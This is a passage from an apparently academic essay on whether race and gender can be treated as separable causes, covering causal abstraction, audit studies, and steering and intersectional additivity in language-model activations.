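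The two studies differ in ways that might explain this. Karvonen and Marks edited larger models at every layer and token, using one direction for each attribute. Nguyen and Tan edited a single token at a single layer, using dimensions they had chosen by their effect on decisions with one prompt. Those dimensions may therefore contain a good deal of information about how Gemma reaches a decision with that prompt. The effect of even a single direction can depend on context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) steered a model's answers to questions about chakras, and the same intervention had opposite effects with an empty prompt and after a long conversation.

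The engineer also has to decide which differences between candidates to treat only as signals of race. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also indicate prestige, region and academic focus. If an employer has a legitimate interest in any of these, a model that treats Howard and Georgetown graduates identically may be leaving out more than race. Comparing interview rates can establish that the gap has closed, but not whether it was right to close all of it.

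## Can the category be changed while everything else stays fixed?

Editing the race on a candidate's résumé and leaving the rest alone makes sense only if the rest isn't part of the candidate's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that researchers who study discrimination with causal models wrongly make this kind of assumption. In their view, much of what these researchers treat as an effect of sex or race is part of sex or race itself.

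### Berkeley admissions

Their main example is a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied but only 35% of the women. This gap arose because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place, and it disappeared within departments. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one department accepts half of its applicants and another accepts a fifth, regardless of sex. If 80% of the men and 50% of the women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, then 44% of the men and 35% of the women get in.

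Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal models, represents the case with two equations:

department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

Pearl wants to know whether sex has a direct effect on admission, apart from its effect through the choice of department. He imagines making everyone apply to mathematics, then comparing admissions when all the forms say "male" with admissions when they all say "female". This comparison relies on modularity, the assumption that you can change one causal link in a system without altering the others. Here it means that making everyone apply to mathematics doesn't change how sex affects the committee's decisions.

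Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object in four steps:

1. The model treats sex and choice of department as separate things, one of which causes the other.
2. Because the model is modular, it implies that one could break the link between them and leave everything else as it was, including what sex is.
3. But sex, as a social status, partly consists in patterns like this one. Part of what it means to be a man in our society is that people associate men with mathematics and that more men apply to study it.
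4. Breaking the link would therefore change what sex is, so the model can't isolate the effect of sex as we know it.

The crucial step is the claim that such patterns are part of sex, which relies on the difference between causing something and constituting it. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule rather than cause it, so if you take away a hydrogen atom, you no longer have water. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope similarly help constitute Catholicism. If all Catholics started going to synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays, a modular model would imply that being Catholic still meant the same thing and had the same other effects.

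Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, and that an experimenter could describe such a person to an employer and record the response. But they deny that this experiment would isolate the effect of being Catholic from the effect of attending Mass, because Mass would still be part of what Catholicism is in society at large.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave a full defence of social construction to others, but they argue that sex must be more than a physical trait. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't wrong in the way that sex discrimination is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If teachers and parents also steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be more like sex discrimination. They conclude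 that the groups we protect from discrimination must partly be made up of such social patterns.

This doesn't quite follow. The earlobe example shows that discrimination based on a trait becomes especially serious only if the trait has social consequences, but those consequences could still be separate from the trait. We worry about lead in paint because it harms children, and the harm isn't part of what lead is. Someone who holds the biological account of sex can therefore accept the whole earlobe example. The modularity argument is much stronger for people who already accept a view like Haslanger's, on which subordination is part of being a woman.

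### Perceptions, signals and sticks

If the argument also works for race, it is a problem for audit studies, in which researchers send employers résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. In the best-known one, résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The natural interpretation is that race caused the difference. But if names are part of what race is, a single causal model can't contain both as separate variables. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) defend the natural interpretation without denying that race is a social construction. They begin with three earlier replies, which they find unsatisfactory.

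Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that the cause to study is perceived race. An experimenter who can't change an applicant's race can still change what an employer believes about it by changing the applicant's name. Mossé and colleagues answer that perception has the same problem. If race is inseparable from names and education, then perceiving someone's race is inseparable from perceiving their name and education.

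Weinberger treats names as signals of race. One can change a name without changing race, just as one can tamper with a thermometer without changing the temperature. This restores modularity only if every potentially troublesome feature is a signal of race rather than a constituent of it. Once names, universities and social position all count as signals, little remains of race except appearance and ancestry. That view of race is respectable, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject it, so Weinberger's argument doesn't answer them on their own terms.

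Sen and Wasow describe race as a bundle of sticks, and an experiment as a change to one or more of the sticks. Kohler-Hausmann objected that such a change can also alter how the remaining sticks are related. For example, an audit study might send employers in a city so many résumés from people called Jamal that they change their minds about how common the name is among Black people. The objection is fair for a large policy change, but most audit studies are too small to have this effect. Mossé and colleagues present their own account as a more precise version of Sen and Wasow's.

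### Red and crimson

Suppose a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one. We could explain this by saying that the object was crimson or that it was red. Both explanations seem right, and each belongs to its own causal model. Whether the bird pecks depends on the exact shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) in the detailed model, and on the colour (red or blue) in the simple one. An alignment is a function that maps states of the detailed model to states of the simple one. Here, it maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

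Almost any translation counts as an alignment, so Mossé and colleagues add a condition called causal consistency, which requires that making a change and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change. If we paint the crimson object cyan, the bird doesn't peck, and the alignment translates the result as "blue, no peck". If we translate first, crimson becomes red, and switching red to blue in the simple model also gives "blue, no peck". If the bird pecked at crimson objects but ignored scarlet ones, the alignment would fail, because knowing that an object was red wouldn't tell you what the bird would do.

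Nobody can turn a red object blue and keep its shade, so a single causal model with separate variables for colour and shade would violate modularity. Yet colour still causes pecking. Mossé and colleagues treat race the same way, putting race in the simple model and its constituents, such as appearance, ancestry, name and education, in the detailed one. Each model has to be modular, but race doesn't have to be independent of its constituents, just as colour doesn't have to be independent of shade.

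A résumé is also a simplified description of a person, so an audit study uses a second alignment, which keeps what is on the résumé and drops the rest. The study measures an effect of race if the two alignments agree:

P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2)).

Here "do" means that someone sets the value instead of just observing it.

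The equation holds exactly only if every way of changing race on a résumé has the same effect. Suppose that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" lowers the callback rate from 15% to 10%, while changing "Harvard" to "Howard" lowers it from 15% to 12%. Both changes would typically change the applicant's most likely race, but race seems to have an effect of five percentage points in one case and three in the other. The alignment is then only approximately consistent.

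Mossé and colleagues expect a correct theory of race to give a largely consistent alignment, since big discrepancies would suggest that the theory's constituents were wrong. This seems optimistic. Jade is a good category even though it covers two minerals with different properties, and a race might be real yet have very different effects depending on how it shows. They concede that nobody knows whether any plausible alignment would be consistent across many settings.

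### Choosing what to hold fixed

The framework leaves open which features belong to race, how close to consistent an alignment must be, and which comparisons matter for discrimination. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that these are partly moral questions. One of their examples is a US Supreme Court case about an employer who fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. The judges disagreed about whether to hold sexual orientation fixed while changing sex, and the definition of causal consistency can't settle that disagreement.

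An experiment can also hold fixed a feature that is part of the category. Suppose two actors, a man and a woman, attend job interviews in skirts and give the same answers. A researcher who believes that clothing is part of gender could run this study to find out how employers treat men who don't conform to gender norms. So Mossé and colleagues have answered the claim that causal models of discrimination are impossible, but they have conceded much of what motivated it. Researchers still need an account of what race or gender is, and of which differences matter, before they can interpret an experiment's result.

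Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, questions the assumption, shared by both sides of the earlier debate, that an effect of race has to hold everything else equal. For example, a prosecutor might read arrest files and decide whether to bring charges. One could compare a Black and a White person both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, or a Black person arrested in Brownsville and a White person arrested on the Upper East Side, which is rich and largely White. Leavitt holds that both comparisons give causal effects of race, because the same prosecutor could receive any of these files. The first gives an all-else-equal effect, and the second gives a within-race effect, which lets other traits vary with race as they do in society.

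The choice between estimating an all-else-equal effect and a within-race effect can change a finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates and found that the all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, while the within-race effect was clearly positive.

This reply depends on separating membership in a race from the traits associated with it. Leavitt separates them by basing membership on actual or presumed descent, so a White person in Brownsville is unexpected but still White. Haslanger's definition also requires a privileged or subordinate social position, so someone who accepts it can't separate the two as cleanly.

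### From people to activations

None of these arguments is about activations. The closest work that is, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), uses alignments and causal consistency to test claims about neural networks. Thomas Icard co-wrote both that paper and the one on discrimination by Mossé and colleagues, who cite the definitions in *Causal Abstraction* but don't apply their own account of race to language models. Geiger and colleagues mention a job applicant's ethnicity as an example of a real-world concept, but don't ask whether it can change on its own. Their worked example is a model that reads restaurant reviews, where food, service, noise and ambiance are separate causes of the text. A restaurant can get noisier without changing what good food is, but ethnicity, names and neighbourhoods may not be so easy to change separately. Applying the modularity argument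 to gender and race directions is therefore an inference from these papers, and doesn't appear in any of them.

Activations are easier to edit than people, because a researcher can change an activation along one direction and leave every perpendicular direction at that layer exactly as it was. Geiger and colleagues count perpendicular directions as separable components for this reason. The modularity argument is therefore only an objection to describing such an edit as a change of gender or race and nothing else, not to the possibility of making it.

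That description often rests on pairs of inputs that differ in one word. Park and colleagues treat "king" and "queen" as differing only in gender. But a king's wife is a queen, while a queen's husband is usually a prince, so the two words also differ in how people get the title. Similarly, changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about a Catholic priest suggests a breakaway church, a protest or a work of fiction, because the Catholic Church ordains only men. A direction fitted to many such pairs would partly represent the break with expectations. On the biological account of gender, this is an ordinary confounder, and a researcher should look for better pairs. If the expectations are part of gender, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would presumably argue, no choice of pairs can remove them and leave gender intact.

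Leavitt's distinction also applies to the six sentences about engineers and nurses. Changing "she" to "he" in a sentence about an engineer moves the activation by (2, 0), which is an all-else-equal contrast. In the mean difference, (2, 2/3), occupation varies with gender, as in a within-race effect. Suppose that later layers compute a recommended salary that rises by $1,000 for each unit of the pronoun coordinate and $3,000 for each unit of occupation. Adding (2, 0) raises the salary by $2,000, and adding the mean difference raises it by $4,000. Including occupation is a mistake if the researcher meant to change only the pronoun, or if the sample misrepresents how men and women are distributed over occupations. Otherwise, $4,000 is the correct average difference between the salaries recommended for men and women, including the part due to their different occupations.

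But steering can't answer every question about a category. Mossé and colleagues discuss a child called Oona who isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones*. We can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or if society had different norms about childhood. Steering is like making Oona an adult, because it moves one text towards another category without changing the model's weights, and so without changing anything the model has learned about the categories. To imitate a change of norms, we would have to change the weights, for instance by training the model on text from a society where engineering is as common among women as among men.

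### Where is the category, and according to which alignment?

To test whether a network implements a simple causal model, researchers match each variable in the simple model to some part of the network's activations. They then replace that part with the corresponding activations from another input and check whether the output changes as the simple model predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a common score for this test, the proportion of swaps on which the network and the simple model agree.

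The six sentences show that a perfect score doesn't identify a single direction. In the simple model, gender determines whether the next sentence contains "his" or "her", and occupation determines whether it mentions a workshop or a hospital. Suppose the network writes "his" if the pronoun coordinate is above 2, and "workshop" if the occupation coordinate is above 2. Copying the pronoun coordinate from the male engineer, (3, 3), to the female nurse, (1, 1), gives (3, 1), and the network writes "his" and "hospital", as it should. Copying the position along the mean-difference direction instead gives (3.4, 1.8), which produces the same output. Both alignments pass for all twelve possible swaps between different kinds of sentence. Their results would differ only if the output depended on the exact value of the occupation coordinate, as the salary did.

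The test becomes worthless if the alignment can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can then be aligned with any algorithm. They even got perfect scores on the test from language models with random weights, using a task that requires working out who receives something. Restricting alignments to linear maps avoids this problem, but makes the result depend on the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues also found that perfect scores required less complex maps as training went on. This suggests that success with a simple map is better evidence that the model has learned a category than success with a complicated one.

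Different methods can give conflicting evidence about whether a model represents a category. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that steering along race changed a model's decisions about loan applications, but sparse autoencoders at four layers revealed no features for race. The paper suggests that the information is spread over many features. Its search for features also controlled for income, credit score and county, so someone who counts neighbourhood or economic position as part of race could object that the search excluded part of what it was looking for.

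A claim to have found gender or race in a model is therefore incomplete without the simple causal model, the kind of alignment and the outputs tested. For a social category, researchers should also state which features they count as part of it. Two researchers could agree about every activation and still locate race in different places because they disagree about whether a university counts as part of race.

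### Does "Black" plus "woman" make "Black woman"?

Researchers who fit one direction for race and another for gender often assume that the two can be added together. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the idea of intersectionality, argued that studying racism and sexism separately misses much of the discrimination that Black women face. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) quotes her description of the intersectional experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

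Additivity is a separate issue from modularity. For example, two drugs can interact, so that their effects aren't additive, even though a doctor can prescribe either one alone. Mossé and colleagues argue that adding an interaction between race and its signals to a causal model doesn't solve the modularity problem, because doing so already assumes that the two can be varied separately.

For activations, one can measure the interaction by comparing the averages for four groups:

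interaction = Black women − Black men − White women + White men.

If the effects of race and gender add up, the interaction between them is zero. Suppose instead that White men are at (0, 0, 0), Black men at (1, 0, 0), White women at (0, 1, 0) and Black women at (1, 1, 1), where the third coordinate represents a stereotype that people apply only to Black women. The interaction is then (0, 0, 1). With equal numbers in each group, the mean-difference directions are (1, 0, 1/2) for race and (0, 1, 1/2) for gender. Removing both leaves only the position along (−1, −1, 2), which is 0 for White men and Black women and −1 for Black men and White women. The average position no longer differs by race or by gender, but among women, race can still be predicted perfectly from position.

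Early studies of word representations looked for such effects, but their results are hard to interpret. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) generally found larger biases when it compared the most privileged group with African American women than when it compared groups by race or gender alone. Rahul and colleagues explain why this kind of result doesn't establish an interaction. Suppose that a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. If the effects add up, a Muslim woman is five points from the starting point, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. This is further than someone with either identity alone, even though the two effects don't interact.

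They therefore compared the effect of each combination with the sum of its parts' separate effects. Thirteen open models answered questionnaire items about 10,000 invented Indian personas, who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. The usual criterion flagged 7.1% of 738 combinations as intersectional, while the comparison with the sum flagged 3.0%. On artificial data without interactions, the usual criterion and its standard significance test wrongly flagged an average of 66 combinations, compared with 0.09 for the comparison with the sum. The largest interactions in every model were between gender identity and sexual orientation. Adding the separate effects therefore seems to approximate most combinations well but a few poorly, at least in how models describe people.

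Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested additivity in activations. They wrote conversations in which a user drops hints about race, gender or age and then asks for five films. For each pair of attributes, they recorded how far the hints moved the activation from that of a neutral conversation, and fitted

v(both) ≈ α × v(race) + β × v(gender).

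Exact addition would give α = β = 1. In a Llama model, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80. The fit is 1 minus the ratio of the error's length to the length of v(both), so a perfect fit is 1. Across five models and three pairs of attributes, the fit averaged 0.65 with both vectors, compared with 0.44 with only one.

The evidence that race and gender roughly add up is weaker than it looks, because the conversations that hinted at both reused the hints from the conversations that hinted at only one. The vectors may therefore represent particular remarks, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, rather than race and gender in general. When Yan and colleagues used vectors from a different conversation about the same groups, the fit fell below 0.1. They acknowledge that their design can't separate the topic of a hint from what it suggests about the user.

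When both kinds of hint were given, the films changed 28 to 38% less than the sum of the changes from each kind alone. Yan and colleagues measured change as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between vectors for the plot summaries. With this measure, the combined change can be smaller than the sum even when the vectors add exactly. For example, if the neutral summaries are at (1, 0, 0), one hint adds (0, 1, 0) and another adds (0, 0, 1), then each hint alone gives a change of 0.29 and both together give 0.42, which is 28% below the sum. A result from Llama is more convincing evidence that the hints interact. Hints that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of films with racial stereotypes by 26 percentage points when other hints suggested a woman, but only by 10 when they suggested a man.

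They also tried to remove one attribute while keeping the other. They averaged the vectors for each attribute over many conversations, subtracted the part that overlapped with the other attribute, and ablated what was left, often more strongly than full removal requires. This clearly reduced the stereotyped films for the intended attribute in 7 of 18 tests, and in 3 of those 7 the other attribute was unaffected. In the clearest case, removing gender from Mistral lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and hardly changed the share of race-stereotyped ones. In Qwen3-8B, an attempt to remove only one of race and age reduced the stereotyped films for both.

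Models may also ignore one of two identities when they simulate people. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) asked eight models to predict how groups such as Black Republicans answer survey questions. In 75 to 82% of cases, the model's error for the combined group looked more like its error for one of the two traits than like the sum of both errors. These percentages exaggerate the effect because the sum double-counts any mistake a model makes about Americans in general.

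A fairer comparison in the same paper uses each group's difference from the average American. Among real people, adding the two traits' differences worked better than using the better single trait in 44.4% of cases, close to the 49.3% expected from exact addition given the noise in the survey. For GPT-4o-mini, adding them worked better in only 9.3% of cases, compared with an expected 29.7%. So opinions were nearly additive in the real groups but not in the simulated ones. As Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out, this doesn't contradict Crenshaw. Black women's survey answers could be the sum of two tendencies even if the way employers and courts treat them is not.

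A more direct test for activations would fit one gender direction to texts about White people and another to texts about Black people, using the same gender cues in both. If the two directions matched, one direction would work for both groups. If they differed, a direction fitted to a mixed sample would mostly reflect the larger group, and removing it could leave some gender information in the activations for texts about Black women.
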